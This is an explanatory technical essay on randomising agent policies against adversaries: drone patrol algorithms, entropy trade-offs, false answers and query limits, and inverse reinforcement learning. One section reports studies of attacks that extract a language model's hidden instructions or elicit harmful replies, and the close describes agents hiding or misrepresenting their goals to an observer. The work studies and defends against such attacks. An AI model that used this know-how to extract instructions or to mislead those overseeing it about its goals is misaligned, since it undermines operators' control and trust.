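2. If the reward is above the floor, there is room for more randomness, so raise β to halfway between its current value and the lowest value that has proved too high (at first 1).
3. If the reward is below the floor, lower β to halfway between its current value and the highest value that has proved affordable (at first 0).
4. Repeat until the reward is close enough to the floor.

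Ten rounds narrow β down to an interval about a thousandth wide.

For a drone with a single choice to make, CRLP and BRLP give the same policy. They differ when one choice leads to another. Suppose a drone first picks one of four districts, the city or three outlying ones, and then one of four headings within it, and the best policy always picks the city and then north. With β = 0.4, both algorithms send the drone to the city 70% of the time. Once there, it flies north 70% of the time under BRLP and 89% under CRLP. Much of CRLP's randomness is in the outlying districts, where the drone picks its heading uniformly but which it seldom visits.

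For one example, Paruchuri and colleagues listed the rewards and entropies that the two linear programs gave for the same β.

| β | Reward, CRLP's program | Entropy | Reward, BRLP's program | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 29.14 | 3.10 | 28.57 | 4.24 |
| 0.4 | 26.29 | 5.44 | 25.57 | 6.82 |
| 0.6 | 23.43 | 7.48 | 22.84 | 8.69 |
| 0.8 | 20.25 | 9.87 | 20.57 | 9.88 |

In the first three rows, CRLP's program gets more reward and BRLP's is more random, so to tell which is better, they should be compared at the same reward rather than the same β. At a reward of 25.57, BRLP's program has an entropy of 6.82, while interpolating between CRLP's rows gives about 6.

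The paper probably has the two rewards in the last row (β = 0.8) the wrong way round. By the theorem, CRLP's reward should fall by the same amount at every step, but it falls by 2.85, 2.86 and then 3.18. Swapping the two rewards makes the last fall 2.86.

BRLP has two more advantages. An operator who knows that an adversary can't target some state can set the minimum probabilities there to zero and avoid losing reward to needless randomization, whereas CRLP's theorem no longer holds if some states can't be targeted. BRLP also guarantees some randomness in every state where the operator does set a minimum. With four actions and β = 0.4, no action there can have a probability above 0.7. A high weighted entropy doesn't guarantee this, because it is a total, and it can be high even if the policy is predictable at one junction, as long as the policy is very random somewhere else.

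### Is maximising entropy directly a hard problem?

Paruchuri and colleagues justified CRLP and BRLP by writing that functions like H_W are "neither convex nor concave" in x. If so, a solver could get stuck at a policy that no small change improves, even though a very different policy would be better. This can't happen when maximising a concave function under linear constraints, because a policy that no small change improves is then the best one.

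For weighted entropy the claim is mistaken. Apart from a constant factor, H_W is minus the sum of terms of the form x × ln(x/y). The second derivatives of such a term are 1/x with respect to x, x/y² with respect to y, and −1/y with respect to both. The matrix of these derivatives has the determinant

(1/x) × (x/y²) − (1/y)² = 0,

and its diagonal entries are positive. It therefore has no negative eigenvalue, which means that the term never curves downwards in any direction and is jointly convex in x and y. Since y is itself a sum of x's, the term is also convex in the x's alone. A sum of convex terms is convex, and putting a minus sign in front makes it concave.

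Optimisation courses teach this as a standard fact. The lecture slides *Convex functions* derive it in one line from the convexity of the negative logarithm. It is easier to miss in MDPs. *A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes* (2017) proves it for the entropy of the action given the state, and calls the convexity "not immediately obvious".

To see intuitively why the entropy is concave in the expected visits, suppose an operator tosses a coin before each flight to choose between two plans. The expected visits are then the average of the two plans' visits. An observer who sees the drone's state but not the coin is, on average, at least as uncertain about its next action as one who sees both. The entropy of the averaged visits is therefore at least the average of the two plans' entropies, as concavity requires.

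Paruchuri and colleagues repeat the claim in their later paper and attribute the problem to each probability being a ratio of two unknowns. The ratio would cause trouble on its own, but H_W multiplies each state's entropy by y(s), which removes the problem. The claim is correct for the unweighted sum of the states' entropies, also tried in the 2006 paper, because that sum has no such factor. Suppose one plan visits a junction on every flight and always turns north there, while another visits it on one flight in ten and turns north or east with equal probability. Their entropies at the junction are 0 and 1 bit, which average 0.5. But if the two plans' visits are averaged, the drone turns north on 95% of its visits, and the entropy is only 0.27 bits.

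Savas and colleagues pointed out the error when they presented a convex program for path entropy. Their program has similar flow constraints, but its objective uses the flow from each state to each next state in place of x(s, a). These flows are linear in x, so the same argument applies. Savas and colleagues describe the 2006 problem as the special case in which every action has only one possible outcome. But H_W is concave for any transition probabilities, because they don't affect the derivatives above.

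The correction weakens the case for the two approximate algorithms but doesn't eliminate it. In the 2006 experiments, BRLP was on average seven times as fast as the direct method. Savas and colleagues used a randomly generated MDP with 200 states, on which the direct method took at most 155 seconds, their own method at most 150, and BRLP at most 92. BRLP was still the fastest, but the extra minute would matter little to an operator who plans patrols once a day.

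### Spending one point of reward

The drone with a floor of 9 shows how much the choice of method matters.

| Policy | North | East | South | West | Entropy (bits) | Single-action questions | Chance that one guess is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRLP or BRLP | 0.75 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 1.21 | 1.42 | 75% |
| Maximum entropy | 0.648 | 0.235 | 0.086 | 0.031 | 1.36 | 1.47 | 65% |
| Coin toss between north and east | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |

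All three policies earn 9 points. CRLP chooses the three inferior headings equally often, even though flying west instead of north loses 6 points and flying east loses only 2. Flights west account for half of its total loss. The maximum-entropy policy flies east more than seven times as often as west, which makes it more random for the same one-point loss.

The coin toss comes last on entropy and on the number of questions, but no policy that meets the floor protects better against an adversary with a single guess. If the drone flies north with probability p, it earns at most 10p + 8(1 − p) = 8 + 2p. This reaches the floor of 9 only when p is at least 0.5, so guessing north succeeds at least half the time. More generally, the best policy against one guess caps every action's probability and gives each action as much probability as the cap allows, starting with the best action, until none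 is left. With a floor of 8, for example, the drone would fly north, east and south with probability 1/3 each.

Against an adversary who asks until certain, the maximum-entropy policy is close to the best available. Suppose the adversary asks about north, then east, then south. The expected number of questions is 1 plus the probability of east plus twice the combined probability of south and west. The expected loss is 2 points times the probability of east, plus 4 times that of south, plus 6 times that of west. The expected number of questions therefore can't exceed 1 plus half the expected loss, which is 1.5 for a loss of one point. The maximum-entropy policy takes 1.47. Asking about sets of headings wouldn't help the adversary, since Huffman's procedure gives the same averages as single-action questions for all three policies.

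### The exponential rule

The maximum-entropy probabilities follow from a simple condition. Moving a small amount of probability from action j to action i changes the reward in proportion to r(i) − r(j), and the entropy in proportion to ln(p(j)/p(i)). If one pair of actions offered more entropy per point of reward than another, the planner could trade on the difference and gain entropy for free. At the best policy every pair must therefore offer the same rate. Calling that rate 1/t gives

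ln(p(i)/p(j)) = (r(i) − r(j))/t,

which means that p(a) is proportional to exp(r(a)/t).

By an argument like the one for set questions, no other policy that meets the reward floor has higher entropy than the exponential policy p. The divergence between another policy q and p can't be negative, so the entropy of q, in natural units, is at most the sum of q × ln(1/p). Let Z be the sum of exp(r/t) over all actions. Then ln(1/p) equals ln Z − r/t, so the sum equals ln Z − (q's expected reward)/t. If q meets the floor, this is at most ln Z − floor/t, which is the entropy of p when p earns exactly the floor.

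Researchers usually call t the temperature. The policy is nearly deterministic when t is close to zero and nearly uniform when t is very large. With a floor of 9, t has to be 1.98. Each step from one heading to the next loses 2 points, so it divides the probability by exp(2/1.98) = 2.75.

The temperature is also the amount of reward the agent gives up for each additional natural unit of entropy. Multiplying it by ln 2 gives the amount per bit. At a floor of 9, this is 1.37 points per bit, so lowering the floor to 8.9 adds about 0.07 bits of entropy. The agent gives up more reward per bit as the policy gets more random.

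| Floor | Entropy with CRLP | Maximum entropy | Questions at maximum entropy | Chance that one guess is right | Price of more entropy (points per bit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.05 | 95% | 0.46 |
| 9.5 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 1.24 | 80% | 0.87 |
| 9 | 1.21 | 1.36 | 1.47 | 65% | 1.37 |
| 8 | 1.79 | 1.85 | 1.88 | 42% | 3.30 |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 2.25 | 25% | none left to buy |

Giving up 1% of the reward raises entropy by 0.29 bits, about a seventh of the maximum, but the adversary then needs only 0.05 more questions, and its first guess is still right 95% of the time. The number of questions it needs rises almost in proportion to the lost reward. The steep start of the entropy curve therefore doesn't show that light randomisation gives good protection.

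#### Many states

When the agent has a series of choices to make, the rule needs a value that looks ahead. Let Q(s, a) be the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state, and let the value of a state be

V(s) = t × ln(sum of exp(Q(s, a)/t) over all actions).

The best policy takes action a with probability exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/t). V(s) is larger than the highest Q(s, a) because it also includes the entropy of the choice, weighted by t. The agent therefore favours actions that leave it with more options later. This is why, in an earlier example, the best policy took a branch with two further routes twice as often as a branch with one. If all routes earn the same, the state with two routes is worth t × ln 2 more than the other, so the policy chooses it exp(ln 2) = 2 times as often.

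The rule also makes an agent very predictable where mistakes lose a lot of reward. With t = 1.98, a drone would take a turn that loses it 20 points only about once in 25,000 times. An adversary who knows the rewards can look for such junctions. BRLP would force some randomness there, but the operator would bear the full loss in reward.

Savas and colleagues extended the reward floor to agents that run indefinitely, whose total reward and total entropy can both be infinite. They treat the entropy of each step as a "virtual" reward and discount it, as planners commonly do with ordinary rewards, so later steps count for less.

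#### The same trade-off from the other side

An operator may know how unpredictable the agent has to be, but not how much reward it should give up. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), which presents a widely used method for training agents by trial and error, reverses the 2006 problem by maximizing reward subject to a minimum expected entropy. The temperature again sets the exchange rate between reward and entropy. For the drone, requiring at least 1.36 bits of entropy gives the same policy as requiring at least 9 points.

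According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), current versions of the method usually adjust the temperature automatically during training, raising it when the policy is too deterministic and lowering it when the policy is too random. But the required randomness is an average over states, so an agent can meet the requirement and still be predictable in the one state an adversary watches.

Shen and How (2019), in *Active Perception in Adversarial Scenarios using Maximum Entropy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested a randomised exponential policy against simulated opponents. The policy controls a robot at a checkpoint, which has ten rounds to work out whether an approaching stranger is hostile. In each round, the robot can give a hand signal, use a loudspeaker or set off a flare. Shen and How compared this policy with a deterministic planner that gave hand signals while its estimated probability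 of hostility was low, used the loudspeaker otherwise, and never used the flare. A deceptive stranger could exploit this pattern to keep the planner's estimate low. The randomised policy recognised such strangers considerably better.

The randomised robot also had a slightly lower total loss than the planner against a stranger that had learned its behaviour by training. So a random policy needn't perform worse than a predictable one when an adversary can exploit predictability. But the test doesn't isolate the effect of randomness, because the two robots also used different models of the stranger, which Shen and How think explains the small advantage. They chose the temperature by trying several values, without setting a reward floor.

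### What the 2006 experiments measured

In the ten single-drone problems, the highest possible entropy averaged 8.89 bits. The direct method and BRLP both reached it when the reward floor was about 50% of the maximum reward. The direct method found 10% more entropy than BRLP on average. CRLP was four times as fast as BRLP but had about 18% less entropy, and it didn't reach the maximum entropy at any floor from 50% to 100%. Paruchuri and colleagues recommend BRLP as the best compromise, and CRLP when time is short.

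The direct method became slower as the floor rose. Paruchuri and colleagues attributed this to a non-concave objective and a shrinking set of permitted policies. But the objective is concave, so a more likely cause is that a high floor pushes many probabilities towards zero, where the entropy's slope becomes infinite and solvers have difficulty.

The 50% figure is a poor guide to other tasks because the researchers drew the rewards from a random number generator, and a real patrol may include actions far worse than the rest. In the drone example, the uniform policy earns 7 out of 10, so a floor of 70% already allows maximum entropy. The percentage also depends on where the reward scale starts. Adding 10 points to the reward for every heading doesn't change the drone's choices, but the uniform policy then earns 17 out of 20, or 85%. An operator should therefore set the floor in terms of what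 the task needs, such as the area the drone has to survey.

Researchers who train language models have also plotted performance against entropy. *No Free Lunch* (2025) reports that models get better at reasoning tasks as their policy entropy falls during training with automatically checked answers. It cites a formula that Cui and colleagues fitted to such data, R = −a × exp(H) + b, where R is performance, H is entropy, and a and b are constants. Because training changes what the model can do as well as concentrating its probabilities, this curve doesn't show how much performance a finished model loses when randomised. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also describes conflicting findings on whether entropy directly affects performance.

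### Teams of drones

Randomizing reduces performance more when agents have to act together. Suppose two drones must both shoot left or both shoot right. If each tosses its own coin, they disagree half the time. A shared coin would avoid this, and Paruchuri and colleagues note that CRLP and BRLP already work for a team that sees the whole situation and shares a random device. Their harder case is the pair of landmine-clearing drones, because the drones have noisy sensors and can't communicate.

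For such teams they designed an algorithm called RDR, "rolling down randomisation":

1. Find a good deterministic policy for the team, and note its reward.
2. Hold the second drone's policy fixed and lower the reward floor a little. The first drone then faces a single-agent problem, in which the hidden facts include what the second drone has seen and done.
3. Use BRLP to randomise the first drone's policy.
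4. Hold that new policy fixed, lower the floor again and randomise the second drone's policy. Continue in turns until the floor reaches its final level.

Each drone's plan thus allows for the other's randomness. Few turns are needed. With a horizon of two steps and a final floor of 50%, one turn gave an entropy of 1.53 bits, two gave 2.52 and eight gave 2.66. The second turn adds so much because the first randomises only one of the drones. Going from two turns to eight took five times as long and added little entropy.

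With a horizon of three steps, the team's entropy was 1.06 bits at a floor of 90% and 3.62 bits at a floor of 50%. The team's entropy is the average of the two drones' entropies, because the adversary is equally likely to watch either drone. The maximum is 4.75 bits, reached by choosing uniformly among three actions at every step. The team reached less than a quarter of that at the 90% floor and about three-quarters at the 50% floor, where a single drone could reach the maximum.

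The penalty for shooting in different directions accounts for part of this. In one landmine problem with a 70% floor and two steps, dividing that penalty by twelve raised the entropy from 1.87 to 2.53 bits.

Communication can also make a team less predictable at the same reward floor. In *Increasing Security through Communication and Policy Randomization in Multiagent Systems*, Paruchuri, Tambe and colleagues let one agent choose its action first and then decide whether to tell its partner, within a limited communication budget. At a reward floor of 7, the team's entropy was 1.36 bits without communication and 1.81 with the largest budget. At a floor of 5, it was 1.6 bits without communication, 1.83 with a budget of 3, and 1.9 with a budget of 6, which matched a perfectly coordinated team. Communication made no difference at very high floors, where the policy was deterministic, or at very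 low ones, where the team could miscoordinate and still meet the floor.

This problem is non-convex because a partner that hears nothing must use the same probabilities whatever the first agent has secretly chosen, and writing that condition in terms of expected visits means multiplying unknowns. The results also depend on the adversary being unable to read the messages or tell when the agents send them. Paruchuri and colleagues suggest encrypting the messages and sending meaningless data when there is nothing to say.

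## Can the agent make the answers less informative instead?

An agent that randomises its actions usually gives up some reward. If the agent or its operator controls the answers the adversary gets, it can make them false, vague or scarce without changing the agent's actions. Bargaining software controls what it tells the other side, and the provider of an online service controls what its replies contain and how many each user can request. But a drone can't do this to a lookout who sees it pass overhead.

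Sometimes the operator controls the sensors. Udupa, Shi and Fu (2025), in *Synthesis of Dynamic Masks for Information-Theoretic Opacity in Stochastic Systems*, give the example of a self-driving taxi and an observer with access to the traffic cameras. The operator keeps the taxi's route the same but can hide some of the camera images, within a budget, and looks for the rule that leaves the observer most uncertain about whether the taxi ended its trip at a secret location.

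Udupa and colleagues assume that the observer knows the masking rule. If the operator hid a clinic camera's image only when the taxi was there, a blank image would reveal the destination. A good rule therefore also has to hide some images that don't show the taxi, which uses more of the budget.

### From bits to error rates

A yes-no answer has two possible values, so it carries at most 1 bit, and N answers carry at most N bits. An answer carries the full bit only if it is true and the adversary thought yes and no equally likely. If a patrol has sixteen equally likely routes, a truthful answer to "Is it route 5?" carries only 0.34 bits, because the adversary already expects a no.

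Fano's inequality relates the number of bits to the adversary's error rate. Suppose the adversary hears N answers, guesses one of n possible actions, and is wrong with probability e. Now imagine that somebody tells it whether the guess is right. That fact has an entropy of

h(e) = e × log2(1/e) + (1 − e) × log2(1/(1 − e)),

which is called the binary entropy. If the guess is right, no uncertainty remains. If it is wrong, there are n − 1 other actions, with an entropy of at most log2(n − 1). So the N answers left at most h(e) + e × log2(n − 1) bits of uncertainty. The action had H bits of entropy at the start, and the answers must have provided the difference. If no answer can provide more than I bits, then

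N ≥ (H − h(e) − e × log2(n − 1)) / I.

*An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) shows that the information adds up in the same way when the adversary bases each question on the earlier answers, so the limit still applies.

For sixteen equally likely routes and an error rate of 10%, the top line is 4 − 0.47 − 0.39 = 3.14 bits, so the adversary needs at least four truthful answers. The inequality can be quite loose. For three truthful answers, it gives a lower bound of only 12% on the error rate, but the true figure, as calculated earlier, is 50%.

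### False answers

Suppose the agent flips each answer with probability d. If the question divides the probability evenly, the answer still has 1 bit of entropy, but h(d) bits of that come from the flipping and only 1 − h(d) bits are about the action. When d is 0.11, h(d) is almost exactly one half, so the adversary needs about twice as many questions.

| Share of false answers | Bits per answer | Questions needed, relative to truthful answers | Average guesses after one answer (sixteen routes) |
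|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.71 | 1.4 | 4.9 |
| 0.11 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 5.4 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.029 | 34 | 7.7 |
| 0.5 | 0 | no number is enough | 8.5 |

The third column is a good approximation for long lists of actions. According to *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022), about log2(n)/(1 − h(d)) questions are necessary and sufficient to find one of n positions with an error rate that shrinks to zero as n grows.

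The adversary can get close to this number by giving each action a weight, initially equal to its probability. Each question divides the total weight as evenly as possible. After each answer, the adversary multiplies the weights of the actions that fit the answer by 1 − d and the others by d. Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański proved in *Noisy searching* (2021) that a method of this kind needs about H/(1 − h(d)) questions on average, plus smaller terms that depend partly on how certain the adversary wants to be.

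The number of bits can overstate the protection against an adversary who tries actions one at a time. Burin and Shayevitz (2017), in *Reducing Guesswork via an Unreliable Oracle*, consider a guesser who may first ask whether the action is in a set of the guesser's choice, and who may get a false answer. Ardimanov, Shayevitz and Tamo (2018), in *Minimum Guesswork with an Unreliable Oracle*, proved that the best question at every error rate is whether the action has an odd or even position in the list from most to least likely.

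With sixteen equally likely routes, the guesser first tries the eight that fit the answer, then the other eight. A truthful answer lowers the average from 8.5 guesses to 4.5, and an answer with an 11% chance of being false lowers it to 5.4. That chance of error removes half of the answer's information, but the guesser still gets 78% of the reduction in guesses.

#### Choosing when to lie

An agent can also choose which answers to falsify. In *The entropy of lies*, Dagan and colleagues proved that if the agent may lie at most k times, the adversary's best strategy takes roughly H + k × H2 questions on average. Here H is the entropy of the distribution over actions, and H2 is the sum of p × log2(log2(1/p)) over all actions. For 1,024 equally likely bids, H is 10 and H2 is log2(10) = 3.3, so allowing one lie raises the average from 10 questions to about 13. An adversary who asked every question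 three times and believed the majority would need 30.

One lie adds so little because the adversary only has to work out where it was. If the adversary asks q questions, there are q + 1 possibilities for each bid, because the agent lied in either one of the q answers or none. The 2^q possible sequences of answers have to distinguish all these cases, so 1,024 × (q + 1) can't exceed 2^q, and q must be at least 14. Finding the lie takes about log2(q) bits, and q is not much more than log2(1/p), which explains the double logarithm.

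The adversary can also usually detect a lie. Suppose bids range from $0 to $100 and the agent falsely claims that its bid of $45 is above $50. The adversary then asks about $75, $62 and $56, and every truthful answer is "below". A long run of identical answers would be unlikely if the first answer were true, so the adversary rechecks it.

The formula leaves out smaller terms that matter when the list is short. For four equally likely headings and one lie, it gives 3 questions, but the counting argument requires at least 5.

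An agent gains much more if it can falsify a fixed share of its answers. Dagan and colleagues report that when the agent can choose which answers to falsify, up to a third of the total, no questioning strategy is certain to find the action in a general list. If the agent instead falsified a third of its answers at random, the adversary would need about 12 times as many questions as with truthful answers, but it could still become as confident as it liked about the action.

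### Repeated questions and query limits

Randomly flipping answers offers little lasting protection if the agent randomizes again each time the adversary repeats a question. If 11% of answers are false, the majority of three answers is wrong 3.4% of the time, and the majority of five is wrong 1.1% of the time. Repeating every question takes more questions than the weighting method, but it needs no skill.

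*RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014) describes the same problem in surveys on sensitive subjects. Respondents toss coins in secret so that each answer is true 75% of the time, which lets them plausibly deny any single answer. But suppose one person answers the same question 100 times and says yes 75 times. Each yes multiplies the odds that the truth is yes by three, and each no divides them by three, so the odds rise by a factor of 3^50. If yes and no were equally likely at first, the chance that the truth is no falls to about 1.4 × 10^−24.

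Their remedy is to generate the noisy answer once, store it, and base every later reply on it. Repeating the question can then reveal the stored answer, but not whether it is true. Google has used the system in its Chrome browser to collect statistics from users who opted in.

An agent that answers many questions needs to keep its answers consistent. If it separately falsifies its answers to "Is it north?" and "Is it north or east?", the adversary can combine them to learn more than either reveals alone. The agent can avoid this by choosing one heading to report and answering every question as if that heading were true. Suppose four headings are equally likely, and the agent reports the true one 70% of the time and one of the other three 30% of the time. The adversary can then be right 70% of the time by believing the report, and further questions can't improve on that.

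Stored answers work less well when the truth changes in a predictable way. Erlingsson and colleagues give the example of software that reports its user's age in days. The software would need a new random answer every day, and anyone who saw enough of these answers could work out the age. Erlingsson and colleagues suggest that the software either stop after a certain number of reports or rapidly increase the noise.

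A query limit caps the total information the adversary gets, not the information in each answer. With sixteen equally likely routes, four truthful answers identify the route with certainty. If 11% of the answers are false, four answers give at most a 0.89^4 = 63% chance of identifying it. A limit of four is therefore useful only if some answers are false, and it is still needed because the adversary could otherwise keep asking until the errors averaged out.

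Privacy researchers use a similar cap, called a privacy budget, which limits how far all the answers together may change an observer's odds. In the coin-toss survey, one answer changes the odds by a factor of at most 3, so four answers change them by a factor of at most 81. *Adaptive Privacy Budgeting* (2026) describes how to track the privacy lost over many queries, including repeats of the same query.

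The operator has to count every answer that depends on the same secret, because an adversary may use several accounts. The limit and the false answers also affect honest users, who get a wrong answer about one time in nine at a flip rate of 0.11. The defence may leave the agent's task reward unchanged, but it can make a service that depends on the agent's answers much less useful.

### What language models reveal in their replies

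A language model's reply can carry far more than 1 bit, and may include information that nobody intended to release. In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) measured how the contents of replies affect the number of queries an attacker needs. They tested seven models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three versions of OLMo 2 and two of Llama 4. The attackers tried to obtain a developer's hidden instructions, get a harmful reply, or recover text that the researchers had tried to make the model forget.

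The researchers compared four settings, in which the attacker saw the reply's text alone, the text with the model's written reasoning, the text with logits (numerical scores for possible words), or all three. Attackers needed roughly a thousand queries with the text alone, roughly a hundred with logits added, and a few dozen with the full reasoning. The paper also describes the effect of showing everything as a tenfold reduction.

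For each setting, Kaneko and Baldwin estimated the leakage, the number of bits one reply revealed about whether the attack would succeed, then plotted the number of queries against it on logarithmic axes. A slope of −1 means doubling the leakage halves the number of queries. For attackers who adapted to earlier replies, the slopes ranged from −0.97 to −1.03 across the seven models. For attackers who didn't adapt, they ranged from −0.32 to 0.26, so those attackers gained little from the extra information.

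This supports hiding logits and reasoning, but a provider may not be able to eliminate leakage from the text itself. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) studied eight newer models instructed to keep a number secret. The models refused to reveal the number when asked, but their replies to unrelated requests still contained statistical traces of it. A filter that only searches the text for the secret would miss these traces. More capable models tended to leak more.

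### An incorrect lower bound

Kaneko and Baldwin also present a theorem that an attacker with error rate e always needs at least log2(1/e)/I queries, where I is the most information, in bits, that one reply can leak. This can't be true in general. Suppose the secret is the result of a fair coin toss, and the agent truthfully answers the query "Was it heads?" That answer leaks 1 bit, and the attacker then knows the result for certain. The theorem would require at least seven queries (log2(100) ≈ 6.64) even for an error rate of 1%.

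The mistake is in the last step of the proof. For a fair bit, Fano's inequality requires h(e) to be at least 1 − N × I. The proof adds that h(e) is no more than log2(1/e), which is correct for error rates up to one half. Together these give N × I ≥ 1 − log2(1/e), but the proof concludes that N × I ≥ log2(1/e). The correct lower bound for a fair bit is

N ≥ (1 − h(e)) / I,

which also follows from the version of Fano's inequality that Scarlett and Cevher give for this case. At an error rate of 1% it is 0.92/I, and it never exceeds 1/I.

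A factor of log(1/e) does appear when the adversary gets repeated, independent and very noisy answers about the same fair bit. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) shows that the number of answers the adversary needs grows in proportion to log(1/e) divided by a measure of how much the answers depend on the bit. When the leakage is weak, that measure is roughly proportional to I, so the theorem has the right form, although its constant can still be wrong.

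For example, suppose 40% of the answers about the coin are false, so each carries 0.029 bits. By the theorem, an error rate of 1% requires at least 229 answers, but the adversary can reach it by taking the majority of about 130. If it instead stops as soon as one answer has come up 12 more times than the other, it needs only 59 questions on average. Lowering the error rate to 0.01% requires a lead of 23 and raises the average to 115. The average does grow with log(1/e), but it stays far below the minimum the theorem claims.

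For a secret with n equally likely values, Kaneko and Baldwin give another bound, ((1 − e) × log2(n) − 1)/I, which does follow from Fano's inequality. With a million possible values, the attacker needs at least 18.7 bits for an error rate of 1% and 16.9 bits for 10%. This bound depends much more on the length of the secret than on the accuracy required.

*Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) gives a similar lower bound for searching with noisy answers, with a factor of about 1 − e and no log(1/e). The factor is 1 − e partly because an adversary allowed to fail with probability e can guess without asking anything in a fraction e of cases, which saves that fraction of its questions on average.

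The measurements still support the inverse relation between leakage and queries, because the correct bounds also have the leakage I in the denominator. But the measurements don't show that log2(1/e)/I is the minimum number of queries. No adaptive attack in the experiments beat that number, but a better attack might. The leakage estimates also came from a trained network and could be too low. The tests for harmful replies had no fixed secret to identify, since success depended on what the model wrote.

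A provider therefore shouldn't use the formula to set a query limit. In the coin example, a limit of 200 would seem to keep the adversary's error rate above 1%, but 59 questions are enough on average to bring it down to 1%.

### Why more random replies can leak more

Kaneko and Baldwin also changed how randomly the models chose their words. They lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3, which concentrates probability on the most likely words, much as t does in the exponential rule. In separate tests, they excluded more of the unlikely words. Averaged over the seven models, less random replies leaked less information, and attackers needed more queries.

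This is consistent with the case for randomising a drone's heading. The heading is the random draw, so a more random policy leaves the adversary with more to find out. A developer's hidden instructions are fixed before the model starts to reply, and a higher temperature only varies the reply. An attacker who keeps asking then sees a wider range of replies, any of which might reveal part of the instructions. Varying the words also differs from flipping an answer with a separate coin, because the probabilities of the words can depend on the secret.

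Leakage may not explain the whole effect. Kaneko and Baldwin write that lowering the temperature moved the points on their graphs upward in parallel. This would mean that attackers needed more queries even at the same measured leakage, so the temperature probably also affected something the measure doesn't capture.

An operator may need to hide both an agent's next action and its instructions. If a language model bargains for a buyer, for example, a higher temperature could make its next offer harder to predict but its instructions easier to extract. The operator could instead draw the offer with a separate random number generator and have the model write the message at a low temperature.

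## Does hiding the next action also hide the agent's goal?

A drone that picks its headings at random can still reveal its goal. Under the exponential policy, which has the highest entropy for a given minimum reward, how often the drone picks a heading depends on that heading's reward, so an observer can infer the rewards from the frequencies.

### Reading rewards from frequencies

Rearranging the exponential rule gives the difference in reward between two actions from their probabilities:

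r1 − r2 = t × ln(p1/p2).

The action with the higher reward is always more frequent, so anyone who learns the frequencies also learns the order of the rewards. An observer who also knows the temperature t can calculate the differences between the rewards. For the drone with a reward floor of 9, t is about 1.98.

| Heading | Share of flights | Loss relative to north, inferred from the shares | True loss |
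|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.648 | 0 | 0 |
| East | 0.235 | 2.0 | 2 |
| South | 0.086 | 4.0 | 4 |
| West | 0.031 | 6.0 | 6 |

Without knowing t, the observer still learns that the three losses are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3, and one more fact fixes their sizes. For example, if the observer finds out that the operator gives up one point per flight on average, only t = 1.98 fits. The absolute rewards stay hidden, because adding 10 points to every heading's reward wouldn't change the policy.

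The observer has to estimate the shares from sightings, and rare headings take the longest to estimate. After 100 flights, the estimated gap between north and east has a standard error of about 0.5 points, and the gap between north and west has one of about 1.2. This precision is usually enough to rank all four headings correctly.

A drone that always flies north is completely predictable, but it reveals only that north is best. The simpler 2006 algorithms, CRLP and BRLP, also reveal only that in this example, because they choose the other three headings equally often. A drone that tosses a coin between north and east reveals that these are the two best headings, but not which is better. Of these policies, the one with the highest entropy reveals the most about the rewards.

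### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inferring rewards from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, extended the drone's formula to agents that make a series of choices. If p(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, the reward must have the form

r(s, a) = t × ln p(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next state).

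Here γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and v assigns a number to each state. The observer can choose any v, and the resulting rewards will produce the same policy. A drone may turn towards a river because the turn itself is rewarded or because of what it will find there later, and its behaviour doesn't show which.

With 30 regions and four headings in each, the observer has 120 rewards to find. The probabilities in each region add up to 1, so they give only 90 independent numbers, and 30 unknowns remain. The observer can remove this ambiguity, apart from a constant, by watching an agent with the same rewards under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different surroundings. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds the same kind of ambiguity for more general state and action spaces.

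The ambiguity gives the agent only limited protection. Over a whole run, the v terms from one step cancel those from the next, so they change every policy's expected total by the same amount. The observer therefore still knows which of any two policies the agent would prefer. It can go wrong only in predicting what the agent will do after the environment changes, for instance after a bridge closes.

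Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a widely used method, looks for the rewards whose exponential policy best fits the observed behaviour. Maximising entropy under a reward floor produces exactly this kind of policy. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception*, used this match to show a weakness in the defence that Paruchuri helped propose in 2006. They proved that an observer who knows how often the agent takes each action in each state recovers the true order of all policies, for any reward floor above what the uniform policy earns. Their theorem also includes the highest possible floor, but the policy there is normally deterministic and the proof doesn't work.

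A lower floor does slow the observer down, because it makes the drone's headings closer to equally likely. At a floor of 8, the observer needs about six times as many flights as at a floor of 9 to estimate the gap between north and east with the same accuracy. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives general guarantees for such estimates from a limited number of observations.

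The delay was short in the experiments by Chirra and colleagues. They simulated a network defender, grid maps and random MDPs, and gave the observer ten recorded runs in three of these settings. The best policy for the inferred rewards earned nearly as much as the true best policy, even when the floor was very low.

### Misleading the observer

An agent can also behave as if it had a different goal. With a floor of 8, the drone could always fly east, and an observer who took this at face value would conclude that east was best. If the floor is 9, at least half its flights have to go north, so it can't make another heading look better.

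Chirra and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called Max Misinformation. It gives each action an "anti-reward", which is high for actions that a reward-maximising agent would avoid, and looks for the policy with the most anti-reward that still meets the floor. The rewards the observer inferred from these policies were much less useful than those inferred from the maximum-entropy ones.

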